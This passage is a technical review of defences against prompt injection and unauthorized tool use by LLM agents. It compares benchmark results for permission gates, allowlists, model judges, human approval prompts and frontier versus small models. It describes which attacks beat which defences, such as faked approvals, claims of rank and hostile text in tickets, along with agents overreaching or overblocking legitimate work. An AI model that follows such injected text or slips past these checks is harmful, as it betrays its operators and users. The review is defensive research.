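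The average share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 56%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 of the lost tasks and traced about three quarters of them to models misusing the references or sending the untrusted agent the wrong request. The average time per task rose from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds on AgentDojo and roughly tripled on a set of 19 tasks with an operating-system shell.

PFI raised 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation. An alert about a genuine supplier's new account would be correct by that standard, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence about how often users would find the alerts unnecessary.

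PFI also needs a list of trusted sources. By default it trusts no tool results, which would produce a great many alerts. For the tests, the researchers hand-wrote a list that included the company's own email addresses, private files, government and university websites, and two news organizations. Text from these sources goes straight to the trusted agent, so the result depends on attackers being unable to write to any of them.

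### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which lets the model read everything. It applies mandatory access control, a method from operating systems in which every program must follow a central policy. For each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, with arrows showing where information passes between them. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal.

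Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a forbidden path. Its main rule against indirect injection covers any path from a tool $A$ to a later tool $B$, and denies the call to $B$ when

$$\begin{aligned}
&A \text{ returns unfiltered external data} \\
\wedge\;& B \text{ writes or executes} \\
\wedge\;& B \text{ has moderate or high sensitivity}.
\end{aligned}$$

The inbox returns unfiltered external data, and changing a bank account is a sensitive write. SEAgent would therefore block the change in both of the administrator's requests. It checks only whether data can pass from the inbox to the account change, so it doesn't need to determine whether the email influenced the model. The drawback is that the administrator can't use the agent for account updates unless the shop changes the rule's outcome from "deny" to "ask".

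No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% succeeded against an undefended agent. On API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tool-use tasks, SEAgent was about as accurate as the undefended agent and wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Searching the graph took less than a hundredth of a second.

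These figures make SEAgent look much less disruptive than CaMeL or PFI, but its attack rate and false alarms come from different benchmarks. Ji and colleagues did not measure how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the rules would block. Those tasks often require an agent to act on something it has read, which API-Bank's tasks evidently seldom do. SEAgent also clears the graph after each request and uses a separate memory component to retrieve relevant history. With that component on, average accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% for the undefended agent.

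SEAgent assumes that tools are honest and that agents exceed their task only when hostile text prompts them to. The second assumption excludes the over-privileged tool use that Yang and colleagues measured with no attacker present. SEAgent also depends on correct labels, which Ji and colleagues had a language model propose and people correct. It allows any call that matches no rule, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything its policy doesn't list. A developer who forgets to write a rule for a dangerous path therefore gets no protection there.

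Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, labels and lists. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. None fully achieved all three of the qualities it looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The systems that saved users effort typically accepted rules in plain language or had a model predict them, which brings back the errors that precise policies are supposed to prevent.

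### Sources, sinks and limits on damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will fool the agent. It compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which attackers trick people into handing over information or access. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like an ordinary follow-up about staff changes and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text usually miss such well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

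The post's main analogy is a human support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and the employer knows some of the lies will succeed, so it has other systems cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position and applying the same ones to the agent.

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where controls belong. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the administrator's agent, the inbox is a source and the account tool is a sink. The shop can put controls on the account tool even though it can't close the inbox.

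Most attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT are attempts to send private information from a conversation to a third party. A safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when a link would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI attributes most failed attacks to the model's safety training, with Safe Url covering the rest. OpenAI does not report how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts a harmless task, so the safeguard's contribution is hard to judge.

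Guarding the sink works even when nobody recognizes the manipulation. Under the shop's refund rule, a hijacked agent in a staff member's session could refund the maximum of 100 euros on each of 40 orders, or 4,000 euros in all. A limit of 300 euros per staff member per day would cap the daily loss at that amount, whatever the agent has read. The NCSC means this kind of measure when it advises developers to reduce the impact of an attack. The limit also means that on a busy day, some genuine refunds will have to wait for a second member of staff.

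A change of bank account has no amount to cap, but the shop can delay it. It could hold each new account number for two days and, before paying, call the supplier on a phone number already in its records. Honest suppliers would have to wait two days, and someone would have to make the calls, but the rule would also catch a fraudulent email that fooled the administrator herself. Delay helps only with actions that the shop can still reverse. The shop can't recall a customer list that the agent has already sent, so it has to check disclosures before the agent makes them.

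### Asking a person

PFI's alerts, SEAgent's "ask" rules and Safe Url's confirmations all leave the decision to the user. That seems reasonable, since only the user knows what the request meant. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that most relied on frequent prompts to the user at least some of the time.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

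The later article reports a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At PFI's rate of 1.5 alerts per task, a user would reach fifty prompts after about 34 tasks.

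Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. But even if people caught attacks at several times the study's rate, they would still let through many that PFI's evaluation counts as defeated.

Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In Yan's study, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but participants with those rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who had to approve each action. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

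Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a language model review the calls. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the text the agent read or wrote, so hostile text in an email can't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, mostly because it interpreted something the user had said as broader consent than the user had given. The reviewer estimates $T_q$ from the conversation, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

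People may review requests better when they can evaluate what they are approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user can reject a plan for being clumsy, but they suggest that users don't accept everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Such prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so someone who approved a setup script, for example, also approved whatever it contained.

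The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could later trace what had happened. For the bank account, a useful prompt to the administrator would therefore give the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, and the sender and date of the email containing the new one. It would show her request beside these details, so that she could see she had asked only for a list of invoices. It would also tell her how long she has to reverse the change.

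The runtime has to take these facts from trusted records, as the gate in the next section does, because an explanation written by the model may repeat the stranger's claims. The approval should also cover only the values shown on the screen. If the account number changes afterwards, the runtime should require a new approval.

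## Can instructions replace a permission check? Tests on small open-weight models

The simplest way to apply permissions is to write them into the operator's instructions, which takes no new code or training. If models followed such instructions reliably, the shop could list the tools a customer may use, and it would not need a permission check.

Researchers have tested whether instructions can replace a permission check, using models small enough to run on a single computer. Uppala studied requests from a person for something outside the agent's permissions. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) studied hostile text in documents that an agent reads while working for a legitimate operator. Instructions helped in both studies, but how much depended heavily on the model.

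### An allowlist in the prompt

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub and labelled each tool with a domain, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, the model acted as an agent for one domain and received a request that called for a tool from another. For example, an analytics agent might be asked to process a refund. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time and had to call one of them.

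The unauthorized invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model picked a tool from the forbidden domain. Uppala measured it under three conditions:

- **No guidance:** the model saw the tools of both domains and no rules about them.
- **Allowlist:** the instructions named every permitted tool and forbade all others, "regardless of how the task is framed".
- **Filter:** a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

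| Model | No guidance | Allowlist | 95% interval with allowlist | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 30.5–43.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 1.8–7.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 7.4–16.9% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a commercial model from Anthropic, which Uppala included for comparison.

Only the allowlist condition tests whether a model obeys a rule. The paper's abstract misleadingly states that models select unauthorized tools in 48–68% of scenarios "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those rates come from the runs without instructions. The rates with instructions were 4% to 37%. Llama broke an explicit rule in 8 of 200 tasks, not in about two thirds of them as the abstract implies.

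The test's design guaranteed the zeros in the last column, as Uppala acknowledges, because the model had to choose from a list with no forbidden tools on it.

The next table shows how the allowlist changed the rate for each of the four kinds of request, with 50 tasks in each.

| Request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the forbidden operation | 52% → 34% | 62% → 6% | 58% → 12% |
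| Implies it | 52% → 58% | 82% → 6% | 82% → 12% |
| Claims a higher rank | 56% → 34% | 84% → 4% | 96% → 22% |
| Starts with a harmless step | 34% → 22% | 36% → 0% | 38% → 0% |

Claims of rank were the most effective kind of request on Haiku, with and without the allowlist. Uppala calls them the most dangerous kind, but that doesn't hold for every model once the allowlist is in place. Llama was no more likely to fail when a request claimed rank than when it was plain. Qwen failed most often when the request only implied the forbidden action, and the allowlist did not reduce those failures. Their rate rose from 52% to 58%, but that is a difference of three tasks and could easily be chance. A defence that caught every claim of rank would have prevented only 17 of Qwen's 74 failures.

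These rates probably overstate how often a live agent would violate the allowlist. The model had to call a tool, so it could obey the allowlist only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the request, whereas a live agent can usually decline or ask a question. Uppala also tried only one wording of the allowlist, without worked examples or a reasoning step, so a better prompt might lower the rates.

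The proxy behind the filter reads the agent's role $r$ from a signed token and looks up the domains $D(r)$ open to that role. If $A(t)$ is the set of labels on tool $t$, the proxy lists the tool when

$$A(t) \cap D(r) \neq \varnothing.$$

It checks the permission again when the model calls a tool. Listing the tools took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a local machine, while a model typically needs at least half a second to respond. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

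The proxy's rule needs careful labelling because one shared label is enough to grant access. An analytics agent can use a tool labelled both "analytics" and "payments". Like the simple role-based rule, the proxy's rule ignores the arguments. The role also belongs to the agent, so the shop would have to issue different tokens for customers and staff.

### Ordinary requests and impossible ones

Uppala then let the models decide whether to call a tool. The models received 140 requests that their permitted tools could handle and 100 that those tools could not.

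| Model | Permitted requests done correctly: no guidance / allowlist / filter | Impossible requests with no tool call: allowlist / filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% / 77.9% / 82.1% | 13% / 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% / 60.7% / 48.6% | 35% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% / 19.3% / 18.6% | 99% / 99% |

The proxy did not refuse any permitted call that a model attempted. Qwen still did 12 points worse with the filter than with the allowlist, so the shorter list of tools must have changed which calls Qwen attempted. Qwen also became much less likely to call a tool when it had no suitable one, and the same tendency may have made it fail some permitted requests.

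Haiku almost never called a tool for an impossible request, which suggests that forcing a choice hid its usual response of doing nothing. But it also completed fewer than one in five permitted requests, so good judgement doesn't fully explain its restraint.

Filtering doesn't ensure that the agent responds sensibly. Llama called some tool for 71% of the impossible requests even with the forbidden tools removed. In the shop, the agent might respond to a customer's refund request by looking up the same order again. Qwen usually made no call with the filter on, but it explicitly refused only 27% of the impossible requests. Some of its other responses may have been requests for clarification, which Uppala did not count separately.

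### Hostile text in tickets and logs

Shayoni and colleagues simulated an agent that helps run a computer network. An operator asks it to investigate a problem, such as lost data packets, and it receives a ticket, log, chat message or piece of documentation. It then proposes one call to one of six mock tools. Three tools look up routine information, and one opens an incident ticket. Of the two more dangerous tools, one reveals the network's internal layout and the other changes its configuration.

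The benchmark tests three models on 80 attack scenarios each, for a total of 240 cases. In half of the scenarios, the hostile text is an open instruction to ignore policy or make a change immediately. The stronger attacks imitate authority, for example with a fake manager approval or documentation update.

The researchers tested six defences and compared them with no defence. The first was a set of safety instructions telling the model that documents are untrusted and that a configuration change needs a verified approval. One variant repeated these instructions after the document, and another variant put markers around the document to show that it was data. In the fourth defence, a second call to the same model judged the proposed action. The last two used ordinary code. One blocked all configuration changes, and the other was a gate that checked trusted approval records.

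The table gives the unsafe tool-action rate, which is the share of completed cases in which the action finally executed was unsafe.

| Defence | All attacks | Open attacks | Imitated authority | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| Safety instructions | 25.6% | 13.4% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Repeated reminder | 21.7% | 10.8% | 32.5% | 56.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
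| Marked text | 18.3% | 8.3% | 28.3% | 48.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Model as judge | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 28.8% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Blanket block | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Approval gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages for the prompt-based defences mostly reflect Qwen. With safety instructions, 61 unsafe actions remained, 51 of them by Qwen. Attacks that imitated authority succeeded nearly three times as often as open ones, which makes sense because the instructions made approval the deciding factor, and these attacks convincingly faked it.

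The instructions also worked much better for some actions than for others. Unsafe configuration changes fell from 186 to 50, but 11 of the 12 attempts to obtain the network layout still succeeded. The instructions set out the approvals needed for a configuration change, so the models may have treated lookups as harmless.

Each of the three models faced four of these layout attacks, and eleven of the twelve succeeded. At least three must therefore have succeeded against Llama. Llama took only three unsafe actions in total with safety instructions, so the layout attacks account for all of them. All three were disclosures rather than unapproved configuration changes.

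### Overblocking and the approval gate

The blanket block's low unsafe rate of 5% reflects the benchmark's mix of attacks more than the strength of the defence. The block stopped every configuration change but none of the layout lookups, so its 12 failures were the 12 layout attacks. If half of the attacks had sought the layout, the rate would have been 50%.

The block's drawback appears only in a separate test of ten legitimate, approved changes. The block refused all ten with each of the three models, 30 cases in total. Shayoni and colleagues call refusing a safe and useful call "overblocking". A slightly broader block that also covered the layout tool would have matched the gate's score of zero on the attacks, but it would still have refused every approved change. Tests therefore need legitimate requests as well as attacks to distinguish a good permission check from a disabled tool.

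The gate allows a configuration change only if the company's change-management records contain a matching approval. If the model proposes tool $t$, device $d$ and change $p$, and the record approves $t^*$, $d^*$ and $p^*$, the rule is

$$\text{approved} \wedge \text{in window} \wedge t=t^* \wedge d=d^* \wedge p=p^* \wedge \text{ID present}.$$

"In window" means the change falls within its scheduled maintenance period, and the ID is the change request's reference number. The gate also restricts access to the network layout. When it refuses a call, it runs a harmless one instead, such as fetching logs, so 99.2% of the attack cases still ended with a useful action. The gate allowed all 30 approved changes.

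In another test, the researchers altered the approval details, for example by naming the wrong device or leaving out the reference number. The gate allowed all 10 valid versions and blocked all 90 altered ones.

The gate's result of 0 in 240 has a 95% upper bound of 1.58%. The researchers used the Wilson interval, whose upper end for zero failures in $n$ cases is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{240+1.96^2}\approx 1.58\%.$$

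That conclusion treats the gate as a black box and relies only on the 240 cases. The gate's code supports a stronger conclusion, because the rule refuses any configuration change without a valid approval record, and no attack scenario had one. Neither argument covers cases where an attacker can create an approval or someone approves a harmful change by mistake. In both, the gate will allow the change. The rule also doesn't check who is asking, so a system with several kinds of caller would need an identity condition too.

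The models with safety instructions also carried out all 30 approved changes, but this doesn't show that they verified the approvals. Their instructions required a verified approval, yet only the gate could read the approval record. The models had to rely on the operator's task and the text of the change ticket, and a forged ticket can contain the same text.

### A model as the access decision

The judge in NetInjectBench received the operator's task, the proposed call and a general description of which tools were powerful. It did not receive the hostile document, so the document could influence it only through the call's arguments. If the judge marked the call as unsafe or unverified, the runtime executed a harmless call instead.

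The judge let through 24 unsafe actions, 23 of them by Qwen. Only four attacks on each model were aimed at the network layout, so at least 19 of Qwen's unsafe actions were configuration changes. The judge had no evidence that any of these changes had been approved and could have blocked them all as unverified.

The 10% rate also makes the judge look more effective than it was. The judge blocked 36 of the 240 proposed calls and let 24 unsafe ones through, so at most 60 proposals were unsafe, compared with 198 from undefended models. Something else, most likely safety instructions, must have made the proposals safer before the judge saw them. Safety instructions by themselves left 61 unsafe actions. The judge stopped at most 36 of the 60 unsafe proposals, or 60%.

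The main problem with this design is that an approved change and an unapproved one can involve the same task, tool, device and settings. The judge receives identical information in both cases and cannot distinguish them, so a more accurate model would not solve the problem. Shayoni and colleagues did not test the judge on approved changes, so how often it wrongly blocks them is unknown. Giving it the approval record would supply the missing facts, but it would then only be comparing a few fields, which the gate already does without error.

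This weakness differs from the one Chen and colleagues found, where a model's verdict had little influence on the action it preferred. Here the runtime enforced the verdict, which was sometimes wrong. More recent models also make such errors when they act as outside guards. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, let violations through in 10% to 17% of threat episodes.

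### The same models in both studies

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. The relative reduction is the share of the original failures that instructions eliminated.

| Model | Study | Without instructions | With instructions | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uppala | 66.0% | 4.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shayoni and colleagues | 58.8% | 3.8% | 94% |
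| Qwen 2.5 7B | Uppala | 48.5% | 37.0% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Shayoni and colleagues | 96.3% | 63.8% | 34% |

The close match for Llama is partly a coincidence. Uppala wrote instructions that listed individual tools and tested requests that were themselves the problem, while Shayoni and colleagues gave general safety rules and put the attack in a document. Llama's eight failures in Uppala's test covered three kinds of request, but its three failures in NetInjectBench were all disclosures. With three failures in 80 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

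The difference between the models is more convincing, because two models of nearly the same size responded very differently to instructions in two tests that used different tools and attacks. A developer who tried the instructions on Llama and then switched to Qwen with the same prompt would have seen failures go from occasional to frequent. However, both studies ran these models through Ollama, a program for running models locally, so a quirk in how it formats Qwen's input could have affected both results.

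### Several steps and repeated attempts

Both studies scored a single tool choice per task and used temperature 0, at which the model picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) instead ran the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 for up to six turns at temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness. They tested each defence against 156 attacks per model, spread over 13 tasks, with the hostile text in tool results.

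| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Safety instructions | 65% | 55% |
| Instructions and marked text | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Tool allowlist enforced in code | 42% | 67% |
| Checks bound to the task | 1% | 8% |

Instructions eliminated 36% of the successful attacks on the 7B model, close to the 34% in NetInjectBench. They had no measurable effect on the 1.5B model.

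The detector is the strongest evidence that small models can detect attacks on themselves. It was the same model, prompted to act as a classifier. With it, no attack on the 7B version succeeded, and the model completed all 78 ordinary test runs. But on the 1.5B version, 10% of attacks worked, and only 37% of ordinary runs succeeded, compared with 50% undefended. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to write one that the detector would miss. And because a detector looks for hostile text, it doesn't help when a customer politely asks for a refund that only staff may issue.

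The allowlist enforced in code did badly because the attacks often misused a tool that the task needed, as in the administrator's account update. Aljumaily and colleagues got much better results by checking whether each call's arguments matched the task. The remaining 8% all came from one task, in which the agent was supposed to write a report and the attack made it write a false one.

The smaller model also made unauthorized calls by mistake when it was not under attack. This happened in 40% of runs with no defence and 35% of runs with instructions. Task-bound checks reduced the rate to zero and raised the share of successful runs from 50% to 71%.

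The instructions were even less effective against repeated attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated that an attacker who made ten independent attempts with the most effective type of attack would succeed at least once, despite safety instructions, 91% of the time on the 1.5B model and 85% of the time on the 7B model.

### Newer small models

The open-weight models in the two main studies date from 2024 or earlier. Tests on their successors use other benchmarks, so the results can show whether instructions are still insufficient but can't update the individual rates from those studies.

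*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B. In static tests, an instruction to identify injections lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 14.8%. With the same instruction, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on a version fine-tuned to resist injections. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against each version, it succeeded about 60% of the time on the original and 17% on the fine-tuned one. Low rates in static tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker.

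In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 16.7% of cases. On a subset of eight models, marking the untrusted text lowered the rate only from 16.9% to 16.5%, while repeating the user's request lowered it to 13.0%.

Newer models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time on Granite-4.2-8B, which IBM released in August 2026, compared with 3.6% on the older Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly because an attack succeeds only if the agent can carry out the attacker's task, and Llama was a poor agent. It completed only 21% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while Granite completed 75%.

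The same study tested Progent, a system in which the model writes its own access policy and ordinary code enforces it. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 small models, in 676 of 13,935 cases. Enforcement in code gave limited protection because the model still decided what the code would allow. The policies also blocked many legitimate actions, and the average share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59% to 44%.

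CapLite instead derives its policy from the tools' schemas. The agent must commit to every state-changing action before it reads any outside data. It can act only on recipients, amounts and other targets that the user states in the request or confirms. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 cases, but the agents completed only 28% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL did slightly worse, at 25%, and Granite failed to produce a working program for it in 68% of runs. Small models can thus be strongly protected against hostile text, but at present this makes them about half as useful.

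### Errors that build up over a session

A test with one decision per task also misses the influence of earlier decisions. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 recent open-weight models act as the last check before irreversible actions, such as deleting files and approving refunds. With no attacker involved, each model handled a queue of ten items, the seventh of which it was not supposed to release.

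In one version of the queue, an earlier item resembled the forbidden one, but a proper authority had lifted its restriction, so releasing it was correct. This made the models more likely to release the forbidden item. Qwen3.5-4B violated the restriction in 2 of 192 runs after an ordinary item and in 58 of 192 after the correct exception. In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that correctly issues a large refund with a manager's approval, then issues another without approval a few requests later.

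The task prompts did not state the rule, so the models had to infer it from each item's details. Clearer instructions might have prevented some violations. But where Tian and colleagues compared the two, writing each item's status beside it worked better than restating the rule. Adding the status removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested it on.

### What the rates measure

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, shows that errors in a benchmark can produce a misleading attack success rate. An earlier evaluation had reported that 62.8% of attacks succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, but 39 of its 43 hostile texts had never reached the agent. The evaluation also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, even for legitimate work. With these errors fixed, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model read the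 hostile text in 41 of them. Shaw warns that this doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacks were subtle and not adapted to it.

Uppala and Shayoni and colleagues both judge safety largely by which tool the model picked, but the same objection has less force against their studies. Their attack tasks had no legitimate use for the forbidden tool, so picking it was a failure whatever arguments the model passed to it. The hostile text in NetInjectBench was part of the model's input, so the model must have received it.

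A model can choose the wrong tool without completing the action. Without a defence, 77% of the outputs in NetInjectBench needed some repair to their format or arguments before scoring. A strict runtime would have rejected some of those calls, so fewer attacks would have succeeded in practice. Conversely, an agent that can't call tools at all will seem to resist every attack. In Shaw's tests, the 7B version of qwen2.5-coder, which had read the configuration file in the Failure Atlas experiment, produced no valid call in ten simple tasks, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

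Results for Llama 3.1 8B without a defence varied widely between tests. It picked a forbidden tool in 66% of Uppala's tasks and took an unsafe action in 59% of the NetInjectBench attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, the rate was 22% when a language model scored the runs and 14% when automatic rules did. It was 3.6% on AgentDojo and zero in Shaw's test. All of these tests use synthetic tasks, and the shop cannot use any of the rates to estimate how often its own agent would issue a forbidden refund.

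## Do stronger models close the gap?

The small models in the previous section often picked forbidden tools even when instructed not to. A developer might switch to a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, instead of adding a permission check. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Uppala's allowlist in 11.5% of tasks, but it is the weakest of the Claude 4.5 models, so its result doesn't settle whether switching to a stronger model would work.

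Published test results conflict. In March 2026, one group reported that attacks on frontier agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while another reported a success rate below 5% for agents with tools.

### Two tests of frontier models

The high figure comes from Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 privilege-sensitive tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, files and personal data. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each rewritten to include a plausible reason. They paired each ordinary request with five random malicious ones, one at a time, to produce 500 attack cases for each model and mode.

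The agents worked in two modes. They either chose each tool after seeing the previous result or wrote a complete plan first.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.6% | 79.1% |

In GrantBox, planning first helped three of the four models, but far less than it helped CaMeL. Even with its policies off, CaMeL let through under 1% of attacks, though in a different test. Unlike CaMeL, GrantBox does not force the model to follow the plan.

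Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Their results only weakly support this, because DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest rate in one mode and the highest in the other, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

The low figure comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer's screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Across all settings, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

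The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. The paper's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the competition.

Both tests included GPT-5, which carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts in the competition and in 71% or 90% of cases in GrantBox. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the researchers tested the models.

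Both tests put the hostile text in content that an agent read while working for a legitimate user, like the supplier's email in the administrator's inbox. Neither tested a caller who asked for a tool they weren't authorized to use. They also included no small models, so they can't show how much a developer would gain by replacing a small model with a stronger one.

### Small and large models in the same test

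Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) compared small and large models directly in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. They had five models produce industrial documents, such as hazard summaries and records of suppliers' quotes, and either hid a hostile instruction in the source document or added one to the end of the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% on Mistral 7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5.

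This is good evidence that a stronger model can be much harder to mislead, but the models in the study only wrote documents, so it did not test privileged tools. In half of the trials, the hostile instruction was at the end of the user's own prompt, where a model could reasonably take it for something the user wanted. Those attacks worked 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for text hidden in documents.

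The 10.7% is uncertain for two further reasons. The paper's list of models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet rather than Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than its predecessor. The researchers also detected successful attacks by searching the output for planted text, which can count a warning as a failure if the warning quotes that text. In one case, though, Claude's warning did leak data, because it flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious and printed the number.

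*INFUSE* is closer to the problem of privileged tools. It tested 19 models in isolated containers where they could run any shell command, and the attacks included creating administrator accounts and stealing credentials. The table shows some of the results, with attack success scored in two ways.

| Model | Attack success, scored by a language model | Attack success, scored by rules | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
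|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |

By the automatic rules, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than all three small models. Ability probably explains part of this, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on AgentDojo. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required, so it carried out both the instruction and the task. Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% is not evidence of robustness because many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

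General capability only weakly predicted how often attacks succeeded. In *INFUSE*, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar correlation with scores on a set of difficult science questions, but it could easily be due to chance (−0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered around 85% of those questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

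The developer seems to matter more than the model's capability. The Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates in the competition, and among the Claude models the more capable ones did better (0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku). A company that chooses its model by general benchmark scores could end up with one that is easier to hijack. Frontier models had an advantage in the test of over-privileged tool use, where three of them stayed below 10%, but that test had no attacker.

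### Why the rates differ so much

Several studies changed one part of a test and kept the model the same. Their results show how the same model can look safe in one report and unsafe in another.

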